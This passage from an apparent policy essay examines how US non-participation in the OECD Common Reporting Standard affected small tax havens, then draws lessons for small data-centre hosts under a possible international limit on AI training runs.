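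The tax scholar David Elkins, reviewing Noked and Zachary Marcone's *International Response to the U.S. Tax Haven* (2022), suspects another, unstated motive, which is that adoption would drive away offshore money that benefits from the lack of transparency. That seems likely, given what the bankers told the courts. Noked and Marcone note that American firms advertise these advantages to foreigners in brochures and seminars. Allison Christians, whom Noked quotes, argued in 2013 that the United States stood to profit from the same conduct it was trying to stop elsewhere.

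American officials can also point out that the United States has exchanged information automatically under FATCA since 2015, but the information it sends is not equivalent to what it receives. The reciprocal agreements refer to the "need" to achieve equivalent exchange, which implies that it has not yet been achieved.

### Company owners and crypto-assets

For a few years, the United States seemed likely to at least close the gap in company ownership records that the Global Forum had noted in 2006. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network starting in 2024.

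In March 2025 the Network exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report theirs, but they could leave out owners who were US persons. Holm's Delaware corporation therefore did not have to name her, although a Bahamian company registered in Delaware would have had to.

The change did not reduce automatic exchange, because the register never fed into it. A foreign investigator would have had to go through an American federal agency and would have needed a reason to ask about that company. But the register would have made such requests easier to answer and given Congress ownership data on which to build a better system. The ownership data that remains is mostly in banks' own files. Since 2018, anti-money-laundering rules have required American banks to ask many company customers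 who owns them. Holm's bank may well have her name on record, but it has no duty to send it to the IRS for exchange.

The United States has been more willing to join a newer system for digital currencies. Under the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), exchanges and brokers report their customers' transactions, and tax authorities pass the data to the customers' home countries. In July 2025 a presidential working group recommended that the Treasury consider rules to implement it. The Treasury sent a proposal to the White House for review on 14 November, according to IFC Review's *Offshore Crypto IRS Steps Closer to Automatic Reporting Under OECD CARF*.

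Progress since then has been slow. An earlier list of commitments, reproduced in TAINA's *67 Jurisdictions Commit to Implement the Crypto Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)*, had the United States making its first exchanges by 2028. The 2026 list gives 2029, a later date than for any of the 75 other jurisdictions, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. In April 2026 an OECD official was still waiting for the American rules, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), and the United States does not seem to have published any text by late 2026.

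The United States' interest in crypto-assets fits the GAO's reasoning about the CRS, because here the country has something to gain from reciprocity. By joining the framework, it would receive data on Americans' holdings at foreign exchanges, and EY notes that the IRS would send other countries data on their residents' holdings in America. If the plan goes ahead and nothing else changes, Holm's tax office could learn about her bitcoin at an American exchange but not about the Australian bonds in her American bank account. Whether it would also learn about bitcoin held through her corporation depends on how far the American rules require reporting on the people behind companies.

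EY reported in May 2026 that the IRS had extended through 2027 its FATCA relief for foreign banks that cannot supply a customer's taxpayer number.

### A note under the table

In 2014, the Global Forum invited all its members to commit to the CRS, except developing countries without a financial centre. The OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings* attributes this exception to those countries' limited capacity and the lower risk they pose to the level playing field, neither of which applies to the United States.

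The Forum's newest review, the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update*, appeared in December 2025. It covers 127 jurisdictions that have started exchanges or promised to; RegFollower counted 129 in 2026. A table shows how many partners each jurisdiction sent data to in every year since 2018. In 2025 the Bahamas sent data to 66 partners, Switzerland to 83, the Cayman Islands to 84 and Luxembourg to 90. Nauru and Niue have entries too, although neither has any financial institutions that would need to report.

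The table has no row for the United States, which appears instead in a note underneath. According to the note, the United States has exchanged information under FATCA since 2015, its reciprocal agreements acknowledge the need for equivalent exchange, and it has made a political commitment to pursue the necessary rules. The note gives no deadline for doing so and leaves out the fact that the data the United States sends lack account balances and controlling persons.

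The Forum is firmer with other jurisdictions. Trinidad and Tobago promised to start in 2018 but, as the table shows, has sent nothing. Morocco volunteered to begin in 2025 but missed that date. That year the Forum identified it as a "relevant" jurisdiction, so it now has to begin by 2028. The Forum uses this procedure to protect the level playing field from financial centres that stay outside, and had earlier applied it to Jordan, Montenegro and Thailand.

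According to the review, 97 per cent of the jurisdictions that committed to exchange information have delivered on that commitment. The United States did not commit to the CRS, so its absence does not lower the figure. The peer reviews have the same limit, since the OECD says they deliver a level playing field by checking "jurisdictions committed to exchanging information". In 2002 the Bahamas had asked for a condition that covered every OECD member. By that standard, the United States still leaves the gap in automatic exchange that Switzerland and Luxembourg once left in exchange on request.

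## What the American exemption did to the pressure on others

The OECD and the European Union pressed small financial centres to join the CRS while the United States stayed outside it. Nearly every financial centre of any size joined, although this unequal treatment could have weakened the campaign. Small centres complained about it but seldom used it to justify a refusal. Tax evaders probably did move some money to American banks, though economists disagree about that.

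### An argument that few governments used

The Bahamas was well placed to object. In 2002 it had asked for equivalent obligations from all OECD members, and by 2016 the United States, the largest member, was refusing the new standard. Yet the Bahamian government did not revive its old condition. The Bahamas Investor's *Frequently Asked Questions on The Bahamas' Approach to Implementation* (2016) reproduces a government paper from September of that year, which treats the level playing field as achieved in 2009. In the paper, the government promises automatic exchange by 2018 and does not cite the American absence as a reason for delay.

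Countries could adopt the CRS through one multilateral agreement or a series of bilateral ones. The Bahamas chose the bilateral route because its government wanted to negotiate with each partner separately. The government said that the OECD allowed this, and that the multilateral convention behind the CRS suited countries with direct taxes, which the Bahamas did not have. The second reason was weak, because other centres without an income tax had accepted the multilateral route.

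The campaign group Tax Justice Network (2016) counted 84 signatories to the multilateral agreement by 19 August 2016. Among important havens, the notable exceptions were Singapore, Panama and the Bahamas. The group accused the Bahamas of cherry-picking the countries it would exchange data with. A centre had a real incentive to do this, because it could send data to the Faroe Islands and lose hardly any business while withholding data on its Latin American customers. The group quoted an offshore promoter who claimed that Bahamian delegations were assuring financial intermediaries abroad that the Bahamas would do exactly this. However, the promoter was a salesman, the group quoting him was hostile, and the government denied seeking a competitive advantage.

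The OECD's tax director, Pascal Saint-Amans, warned that "if they play games they will lose", according to *Bahamas succumbs to OECD pressure to implement the Common Reporting Standards*, a commentary by the law firm Kingsley Napley. The Bahamas then told the OECD that it wanted to join the multilateral convention. The law firm itself raised the comparison with the United States, which also offered to exchange information through bilateral agreements but faced no such warning.

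Panama committed to automatic exchange in stages. Newsroom Panama's *Panama enlarges on OECD commitment* (2016) reported that in April 2016 the OECD's secretary-general said 98 jurisdictions had committed to the CRS and two financial centres, Panama and Bahrain, had not. Journalists had just published the Panama Papers, a large leak of files from a Panamanian law firm. Panama's government promised automatic exchange, but on a bilateral basis. In July it asked to join the multilateral convention, according to the OECD's *Panama decides to sign multilateral tax information sharing convention* (2016), and on 15 January 2018 it signed the CRS agreement, according to Regfollower (2018). The leak and foreign pressure are enough to explain these steps, and there is no clear sign that Panama cited the United States to defend its delay.

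Both centres tried to choose their partners, and both gave up within about two years, though the American example may have made their position easier to defend in private talks.

Complaints about unequal treatment have continued even after tax havens stopped resisting the transparency rules. In 2025 the Bahamian prime minister told parliament that "Not all countries play by the same rules", and that some escaped blacklists with records no better than those of the countries on them (Davis 2025, *Prime Minister Philip Davis's Contribution to the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account*). He did not name the United States. He was recommending a bill to tighten the country's CRS law, because OECD reviewers had found a gap in its anti-avoidance rule and he wanted to close it before the EU could blacklist the Bahamas in 2026.

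### How Switzerland and Luxembourg tried to use the gap

According to the Tax Justice Network, although the United States had not joined the CRS, Switzerland and Luxembourg insisted for a time on counting it as a participant because their financial industries wanted to avoid the look-through rule for investment entities in non-participating countries.

Suppose Clara Holm, the invented dentist, puts her million euros into a managed trust in South Dakota, and the trust opens an account in Zurich. Under the look-through rule, the Zurich bank has to report her. If Switzerland treats the United States as a participant, the bank can assume that the trust will report her, although no American law requires it to. Holm would then have a Swiss account that nobody reports, and the gap in American reporting would spread to banks in countries that have joined the CRS.

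The OECD's handbook let governments presume that other countries would keep their commitments, provided they reviewed their lists by 1 July 2017. The United States had made no commitment to the CRS, so it is hard to see how the presumption could have covered it. Luxembourg was already backing down in July 2016. After a challenge in parliament, the Swiss government later confirmed that it too would exclude the United States. This account comes from campaigners who had opposed the practice and hoped they had influenced the outcome, though they cited a leading Swiss newspaper for the Swiss decision.

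Switzerland was also selective about its partners within the multilateral agreement. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network wrote that it had postponed exchanges with developing countries until 2019, and called this the "dating game" in *Blacklist, whitewashed*. Switzerland had long wanted to protect its customers' privacy, so it had a reason to delay regardless of the American example.

### Whether the money moved to American banks

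Three studies have looked for a shift of money to the United States: Hakelberg and Schaub's *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation* (2018), Ahrens and Bothner's *The Big Bang* (2019), and Casi, Spengel and Stage's working paper *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (2018, revised 2020). All three used banking figures from the Bank for International Settlements, as Johannesen and Zucman had, and compared the change in tax havens with the change elsewhere.

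| Study | Main data | Tax havens | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakelberg and Schaub | Foreigners' deposits and debt securities, before and after 2010 | Fell behind other countries | Havens fall further behind when the comparison group includes it |
| Ahrens and Bothner | Deposits and debt securities, 2009 to 2017 | About a third lower than without automatic exchange | No gain over other non-havens |
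| Casi and colleagues | Deposits of EU and OECD residents, late 2014 to late 2017 | 11.9 per cent lower | 10.9 per cent higher than other non-havens |

Casi and colleagues provide the best evidence that money moved. They collected the dates on which each country passed its CRS law and its banks had to start collecting data, then tracked the deposits that residents of 41 countries held in six havens (Guernsey, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Luxembourg and Switzerland) and in 23 other countries. They found a fall of 11.9 per cent in the havens. Their averages imply that the havens held roughly 380 billion dollars for these residents, so the fall comes to about 46 billion. American banks held about 600 billion, and the relative rise in their deposits comes to about 60 billion. The published article, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), gives a fall of 11.5 per cent in the havens. NHH's *Cross-border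 tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2021), a summary from a Norwegian business school, gives final figures of about 45 billion dollars out of the havens and 55 billion into the United States.

These figures do not trace money from the havens to the United States. More arrived in America than left the six havens, so some of it must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from havens such as Singapore that are missing from the data. The method controls for events in the saver's home country, but not for changes that affected only the United States. American deposits began to climb steadily after the last quarter of 2015, when many countries passed their CRS laws. The Federal Reserve also started to raise interest rates that December, which gave depositors who were not evading tax a reason to move money too.

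Ahrens and Bothner found no shift to the United States after 2014, when the G20 endorsed the CRS. Foreign deposits in American banks grew strongly, but deposits in other non-havens grew at least as fast. Their best estimate is that American deposits fell about 10 per cent behind those in other non-havens, and the margin of error in the bank data allows for a relative gain of at most about 2 per cent. A second dataset, on holdings of shares and bonds, also shows no shift, though less precisely.

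Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement with Casi and colleagues, but timing might. European and other rich-country deposits in America rose sharply in 2013 and again from 2016. Ahrens and Bothner count the first rise as part of the period before the CRS, which makes later growth look less unusual. Casi and colleagues begin in late 2014, just before the second rise. The two studies also cover different savers. Both sets of data are compatible with a modest movement of money after 2015, but neither study settles whether it happened.

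Ahrens and Bothner's better-known estimate is that automatic exchange cut household assets in havens by 67 per cent. They first found that all non-bank assets there were about a third lower than they would have been without it. They then assumed that households owned half of these assets and that companies had not reacted, which doubles the estimated effect on households. If households owned 70 per cent, the same data would imply a fall of 48 per cent, so the size of the fall is much less certain than the fact that it happened.

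Hakelberg and Schaub made the broadest claim, that the United States redistributed wealth towards itself by imposing rules it did not follow. Hakelberg's summary of the study, *The Redistributive Impact of Hypocrisy in International Taxation* (2017), reported that havens lost more foreign investment to automatic exchange than to the financial crisis of 2008. The evidence for an American gain is indirect. Adding the United States to the comparison group widens the gap with the havens, which implies that the United States attracted more money than the average non-haven but does not explain why. Much of the growth also occurred between 2010 and 2014, before any bank had collected data under the CRS.

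All these studies may miss the arrangements that benefit most from American secrecy, because the banking statistics record only the immediate owner of an account. If Holm moves her deposit from Zurich to Miami in her own name, it appears as a foreign deposit in America. If she first forms a Delaware company to own the account, it appears as an American company's deposit in an American bank, and it also stays out of the IRS's reports.

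Danish tax records give a rough idea of how much this could matter. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched about 650,000 foreign account reports a year to Danish residents' tax returns, wealth and bank transfers. They estimate that owners brought home about 40 per cent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began to declare another 20 per cent. A further 10 per cent remained undeclared but was now visible to the tax authority, bringing the total reduction in hidden wealth to about 70 per cent. If the estimate is right, hiding all of the other 30 per cent in American accounts would still have left most of the gain intact.

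Boas and colleagues go too far, though, in writing that the participation of all large offshore centres left "no obvious hole", because their definition of an offshore centre excludes the United States. Denmark also has a well-funded tax authority and relatively little hidden wealth. A Mexican or Colombian saver with family in Miami may find an American account much more convenient than a Dane would.

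The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, reviewed the first ten years of the CRS in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026). The paper reports that the wealth in havens that tax authorities can see is still about 40 per cent below the institute's estimates of the total. It lists American non-participation among the gaps but gives no figure for money that moved to the United States. It does report that British property, which the CRS does not cover, received about 45 billion dollars, or 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016. That is close to what Casi and colleagues found for American bank deposits, so the United States was probably one of several places where money went to escape reporting.

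Weak enforcement inside the CRS may matter as much. At one Isle of Man bank, 81 per cent of the wealth belonging to residents of CRS countries did not have to be reported by the bank. That duty fell on funds, trust companies and other firms, some of them controlled by the customers they were supposed to report. Another study in Parrinello's review found no response to the CRS where havens enforced it poorly. A haven that disliked the unequal rules could join, make little effort to enforce them, and still be counted as a participant.

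### Why the small centres joined anyway

Jurisdictions kept joining while the United States stayed out. The multilateral agreement had 84 signatories in August 2016 and 107 in November 2019, and 125 tax administrations took part in the CRS in 2025. Besides the United States, the countries that Casi and colleagues listed as uncommitted in early 2020 were mostly poorer ones without a large financial sector, such as Algeria, Bangladesh and Vietnam. No leading small financial centre had used the American example to stay out permanently.

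Hakelberg traces this success to the United States. To avoid FATCA's withholding tax, foreign banks lobbied their own governments to repeal the secrecy laws that prevented reporting. Once Austria could send account data to Washington, it could no longer tell Germany that Austrian law made such reporting impossible. A most-favoured-nation clause in an EU directive also required Austria and Luxembourg to offer other member states the co-operation they had given the United States. In May 2013 both accepted wider automatic exchange within the EU, although either could have vetoed it.

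On this account, the United States did more to create the CRS through its power than to weaken it by staying out. Hakelberg attributes the one-sidedness to domestic politics. The Obama administration wanted to catch American tax evaders, who could hardly lobby openly against the bill. American banks and wealth managers could, and they might have defeated the whole bill if it had required them to report their foreign customers.

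The argument explains very well why the Bahamas reported Americans to the IRS, but less well why it also agreed to report Argentines to Argentina. FATCA's penalty does not depend on what a bank reports to countries other than the United States, and the European clause did not apply to the Bahamas. The Bahamas signed its FATCA agreement in November 2014, yet two years later it was still trying to choose its partners under the CRS. FATCA had removed the legal and technical excuses for not sharing data, but the Bahamas agreed to send it to other countries because of pressure from the OECD and the EU.

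### How the blacklists spared the United States

In 2016 the G20 asked the OECD for criteria to identify uncooperative jurisdictions. A country could normally stay off the list by passing two of three tests. The table draws on Knobel's comparison of the original criteria with the stricter 2018 version, and on a Tax Justice Network press release in Tax Research UK's *The USA will avoid being cast a a tax haven* (2016).

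| Test | 2016 version | 2018 version | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange on request | Rated "largely compliant" or better | The same, with reviews that also cover beneficial owners | Rated "largely compliant" |
| Automatic exchange | Promise to start the CRS by 2018 | Exchanges under way by the end of 2018, and with nearly all interested partners a year later | No commitment to the CRS |
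| Treaties | Multilateral convention signed, or a broad network of agreements | Convention in force, or a broad network of bilateral agreements | Original convention in force, amended version signed but not ratified, many bilateral agreements |

The United States could therefore fail the test on automatic exchange and still pass overall. The campaigners considered the rule tailor-made for the United States. They also noticed that the OECD mentioned the country in a footnote to its list of those committed to the CRS, and feared this might count as a pass.

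The leniency helped small centres as well. In 2016 the Bahamas had a "largely compliant" rating for exchange on request and had promised to start exchanging data under the CRS by 2018. It had therefore passed two tests before it sent any data automatically, and neither stopped it from choosing which countries to exchange with. When the OECD first applied the criteria, only Trinidad and Tobago ended up on the list. The special treatment of the United States may therefore have weakened the pressure on others, at least for a while.

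In 2018 the OECD added a rule that covered the Bahamas but not the United States. A jurisdiction would go on the list, whatever its other results, if it failed to deliver automatic exchange "contrary to its commitment", and the United States had never made that commitment. There is a case for punishing a broken promise more severely than a refusal to promise, but a small centre could not safely refuse, because the Global Forum could still set it a deadline, as it later did for Morocco.

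The EU had its own list from December 2017, and the criteria included the CRS. The first version named seventeen jurisdictions, among them Panama and South Korea. The EU was evidently prepared to offend a large trading partner, since it listed Korea over tax breaks for foreigners. In January 2018, the month Panama signed the CRS agreement, officials recommended removing Panama, Korea and six others from the list, according to Steptoe's *Panama joins Common Reporting Standard Convention*. The EU's economic affairs commissioner said a dozen listed countries had sent new commitments since December.

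The United States benefited from a temporary exception for countries that met some but not all of the transparency criteria. The exception was due to end on 30 June 2019, and the European Commission had told a parliamentary committee that the United States could then go on the list. Noked considered the threat credible at the time and complained that the Government Accountability Office's April report on the CRS had not mentioned the deadline. The deadline passed, the United States did not join, and the EU "quietly backed down", as Elkins puts it.

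The EU's retreat showed small centres that a large power could ignore the list, but it did not free them to do the same, because the EU could penalise them with little harm to itself. Davis's worry about 2026 suggests that the threat still puts pressure on the Bahamas.

### Penalties aimed at American banks

Noked and his co-author Zachary Marcone concluded that further appeals to Washington would probably fail. They proposed that CRS countries copy FATCA and act directly against American financial institutions, mainly through a withholding tax. Noked's earlier essay had sketched how this might work. If the EU copied FATCA's rate, an American bank would lose 30 per cent of its income from European bonds unless it identified its European customers and reported them to their home countries. The bank could comply without a new law from Congress.

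The plan faces several obstacles:

- **Unanimity.** A single government that fears for its American business can block EU tax measures of this kind. Hakelberg therefore wants member states to give the European Commission authority over international tax matters, but they would all have to agree to that too.
- **Market power.** FATCA worked because hardly any foreign bank could do without American payments. If only France and Germany imposed a withholding tax, American banks could hold other countries' bonds instead.
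- **Cost at home.** American investors might demand higher interest from European borrowers to make up for the tax.
- **Treaties.** Many tax treaties with the United States limit what European countries may withhold on interest, and governments would have to renegotiate or override them.
- **Retaliation.** The United States could respond with tariffs or taxes of its own, which no small centre could credibly threaten.

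A broad coalition would reduce the second problem, since American banks could not avoid all CRS countries at once. But it would be harder to assemble, because each government would prefer to leave the quarrel with Washington to others and would still receive better data about its own residents if they succeeded.

### The minimum tax package of January 2026

A similar exemption has since appeared in the taxation of companies. The global minimum tax is meant to make large multinational groups pay at least 15 per cent wherever they book profits. If a subsidiary pays less, the country where it is based can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If that country does not, the parent company's government can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

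On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that more than 145 jurisdictions had agreed on a "side by side" arrangement. According to IBFD's *OECD Announces Safe Harbours and Incentive Alignment in Pillar Two Package* (2026), it adds safe harbours for groups headquartered in eligible countries that meet minimum taxation standards. These are mainly for American groups. The G7 governments had agreed in June 2025 that American groups should pay America's own minimum taxes and be exempt from other countries' top-up taxes, except those of the country where they book the profit.

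Suppose an American group and a German group each book 100 million euros of profit in a small centre with no corporate income tax, and ignore the deductions for staff and buildings. If the centre levies a domestic top-up tax, each group still pays the centre 15 million. If it does not, Germany can collect 15 million from the German group, while the American group owes only what American law requires. A centre that mostly serves American groups may therefore attract business by not levying a top-up tax.

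Unlike the American position on the CRS, this exemption is part of the agreement itself. It depends on the home country's own taxes, and the participants will review whether the arrangement is fair in practice. The OECD presented the package as a way to ensure a level playing field. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said the package protected every country's first right to tax income earned on its territory.

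Small states had reasons to accept the exemption. The Bahamas already had a domestic top-up tax, which Davis described in 2025 as a valuable new source of revenue, and the package leaves that tax in place for American groups. Small states had objected earlier to such bargains being made at the OECD. Sir Ronald Sanders, who in 2002 had doubted that the OECD would ever punish Switzerland, argued in Barbados Today's *Breaking the OECD's hold on global tax governance* (2023) that 38 countries should not dictate terms to the rest. He was writing after the UN General Assembly voted by 125 to 48 for a larger UN role in tax co-operation. The Tax Justice Network had raised the possibility of a larger UN role in 2018, when it criticised the OECD's blacklist.

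The Bahamas now sits on the committee negotiating a UN tax convention. Two days after the OECD announced its package, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, which IBFD thought could reduce the American role in the UN's tax work. The convention may give small states a larger say in the rules, but the United States would again be free to stay outside them.

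## What follows for an AI agreement when the largest computing hosts stay outside

Small financial centres had to decide whether to accept tax rules that the United States had not accepted. Smaller countries that host data centres would face much the same decision if governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models and the largest hosts did not join.

In an invented case, the members of an agreement promise to prevent any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on their territory. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A developer based in a member state wants to exceed the limit, so it rents 100,000 H100 chips, a common type made by the American company Nvidia, in a country that has not joined. Each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. After 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run has used

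100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is three times the limit. The developer's staff can do all this from home over the internet.

A jurisdiction becomes an AI haven when it hosts AI development or computing that an international agreement restricts elsewhere. It can become one without passing any law to attract developers. Renting computing is ordinary practice, since most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

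Several governments could try to stop such a run: those of the developer's home country, the host, the country where the chips' owner is headquartered, and the countries that supply the chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities within a country from those its companies carry out anywhere, and warns that neither connection alone gives a government control. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine of the recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. An agreement that covered only activities on members' territory would miss the developer in the example, while one that covered only members' own companies would miss a foreign developer that rented chips inside a member state.

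### Where the computing is

The largest potential AI havens are the major powers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, put the American share at about three quarters and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, but it measured the performance of chip clusters, so the lower figure for China is not evidence that its share has fallen.

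Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. This share overlaps with the 72 per cent but measures something different, because American companies also own data centres abroad.

The smaller hosts are harder to rank because much of their capacity has only been announced. *Compute Forecast*, from the AI scenario project Europe 2031, includes announced capacity in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, compared countries as places to build data centres and put the United States and the Emirates first, largely because big projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India,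 and would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would. If inspections under an agreement slowed construction in member states by a year, developers would have a strong reason to build elsewhere.

Most of these hosts have a small share of computing but are large in other respects. India, Brazil, Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea all belong to the G20 and could bargain over the terms of an AI agreement before anyone asked them to sign it. Antigua and Barbuda, by contrast, had no vote on the OECD report that assessed it. Singapore and Malaysia, which do not belong to the G20, are more like the financial centres in this respect.

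### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No international agreement sets a binding limit on the size of training runs, and national rules don't offer a common starting point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union and South Korea use a quantitative trigger to decide which models their rules cover. The EU places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but still allows them to train such models. Most of the other jurisdictions go by a written description of the model or the kind of content it produces. A host that promised to act once its competitors had "equivalent obligations" could argue for years about whether such different rules were equivalent.

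On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader political agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims, none of which is a limit on training: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors.

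Britain also intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is reasonable for one country, but if other hosts also followed it, they could all wait for each other, as Luxembourg and Switzerland did over bank secrecy. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the United States and China to join.

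The United States has meanwhile acted alone. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access to advanced chips, in which customers elsewhere use them over the internet. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries.

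*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that, under the rule, an exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A customer just below it would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

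The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. If an American and a Malaysian company built identical data centres in Malaysia, normally only the Malaysian company would need a licence for its chips.

The rule had effects within days. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in seldon.report's *26 November 2026 — Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). Banks withheld about 500 million dollars of credit from a Singapore company that planned to lease computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

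The rule restricts Chinese customers, not AI development, so an American developer may still train a model of any size in the same Malaysian data centre. But like FATCA, it lets the United States make foreign companies comply by withholding something they need, without accepting an equivalent duty itself.

### Proposals for states that do not join

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, contains the best-known proposal for dealing with outsiders. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of individual companies, as meeting minimum standards of oversight. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. The haven in the example would then get no new chips, and anyone who used the developer's model there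 to make goods could not sell them to members.

These penalties would work best against a host that needs foreign chips and customers. They would be hard to use against the United States, because members would cut themselves off from the country whose companies supply much of their AI. The tax record also suggests that certification could be too lax. If a country could earn a certificate without limiting its training runs, the certificate would have the same defect as the OECD's 2016 criteria, which the United States could pass without joining the CRS.

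*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and track AI chips to verify compliance. The draft describes many of its numerical thresholds as guesses and suggests that governments might settle such details outside the treaty, as they did for nuclear inspections. If both powers founded the agreement, a small host could hardly complain that its largest competitors were exempt. The plan therefore depends on both governments joining, and they would be the hardest to persuade.

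*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, would impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty is a useful precedent for dealing with outsiders because it forbids members to trade certain chemicals with states that have not joined. This gives those states a practical reason to join even if they have no interest in the treaty's aims. A similar rule for AI chips would be powerful, provided the countries that supply the chips were members.

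### A small host's choice in three cases

No host has yet faced this choice, so how one would behave can only be inferred from how tax havens have behaved. The shares in the table are sums of Epoch AI's estimates, on the generous assumption that every smaller host joins.

| Major powers inside | Computing the agreement could cover | Main source of pressure on a small host |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 100% | Chip supply and both markets |
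| United States only | 90% | Chip supply and the American market |
| China only | 28% | The Chinese market and those of other members |
| Neither | 18% | Other members' markets |

If both of the largest hosts joined, a small host would have its weakest case for refusing, because it could no longer point to a large competitor outside. The Bahamas lost the same argument when it could no longer point to Switzerland after March 2009. The small host could still fairly ask its remaining rivals, the other small hosts, to start on the same day. If they joined one at a time, each host that joined would leave the market and make staying outside more profitable for the rest, as in the haven model.

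Losing access to new chips could offset that profit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate and a host with 2 per cent of it could buy no new chips, its share would fall to 0.8 per cent after one year and about 0.3 per cent after two. Unlike a tax haven that held out, which could serve as many new depositors as it liked, an AI haven without new chips would attract more customers while its share of the world's computing power shrank.

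The host would still have to check what membership would require of the major powers in practice. In 2009 the Bahamas accepted promises from competitors that had barely begun to carry them out. An agreement could also exempt military computing, and then inspectors might see everything in a small host's data centres but only part of what the United States and China were running. A sincere host could join on condition that inspections began everywhere at the same time.

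If only one of the two largest hosts stays outside, it matters a great deal whether it is the United States or China. Without China, the agreement could still cover up to 90 per cent of computing, and the United States could press small hosts through their chip supply, as it already does. A host could object that Chinese developers would train at home instead. That objection is weaker than the Bahamian complaint about Switzerland. Depositors who left Nassau could find similar accounts in Zurich, but China is short of chips, so a Chinese developer turned away in Malaysia may not find 100,000 spare ones at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

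The small host would still lose paying customers by keeping to a limit that China rejected, so it would have a reasonable claim to compensation. It should also doubt that the arrangement would last, because an American government that sees AI as a source of military strength would probably not restrict its own developers for long while China's were free to continue.

If the United States stayed out and China joined, the agreement would leave at least 72 per cent of computing uncovered. The CRS was worth having without the United States because a tax authority gains from each account it can see, even if others stay hidden. An AI limit may not be worth having without the United States, because a limit meant to prevent a dangerous model fails if someone trains that model there.

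China and other members might also threaten the host's exports if it refused the limit, while the United States might withhold chips if it accepted, since the limit would apply to American developers who rented computing there. The host would probably sign some commitment and enforce little of it, as some tax havens seem to have done with the CRS.

If both of the largest hosts stay outside, the members could cover at most 18 per cent of computing. There is some interest in such a group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that middle powers increasingly see the need to co-operate. They might also have some influence over chip supply, because almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. But Taiwan depends on American military support,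 so it is unlikely to cut off American companies.

In this case a small host would be justified in refusing a strict limit, because its customers could move to the United States and its sacrifice would hardly reduce the risk. It would have much less reason to refuse lighter duties, such as keeping records of who rents large numbers of chips, reporting serious incidents, answering other members' questions about a named developer, and refusing to host a run that the developer's own government forbids. That last duty would stop the developer in the example from using the host, though not from trying the United States.

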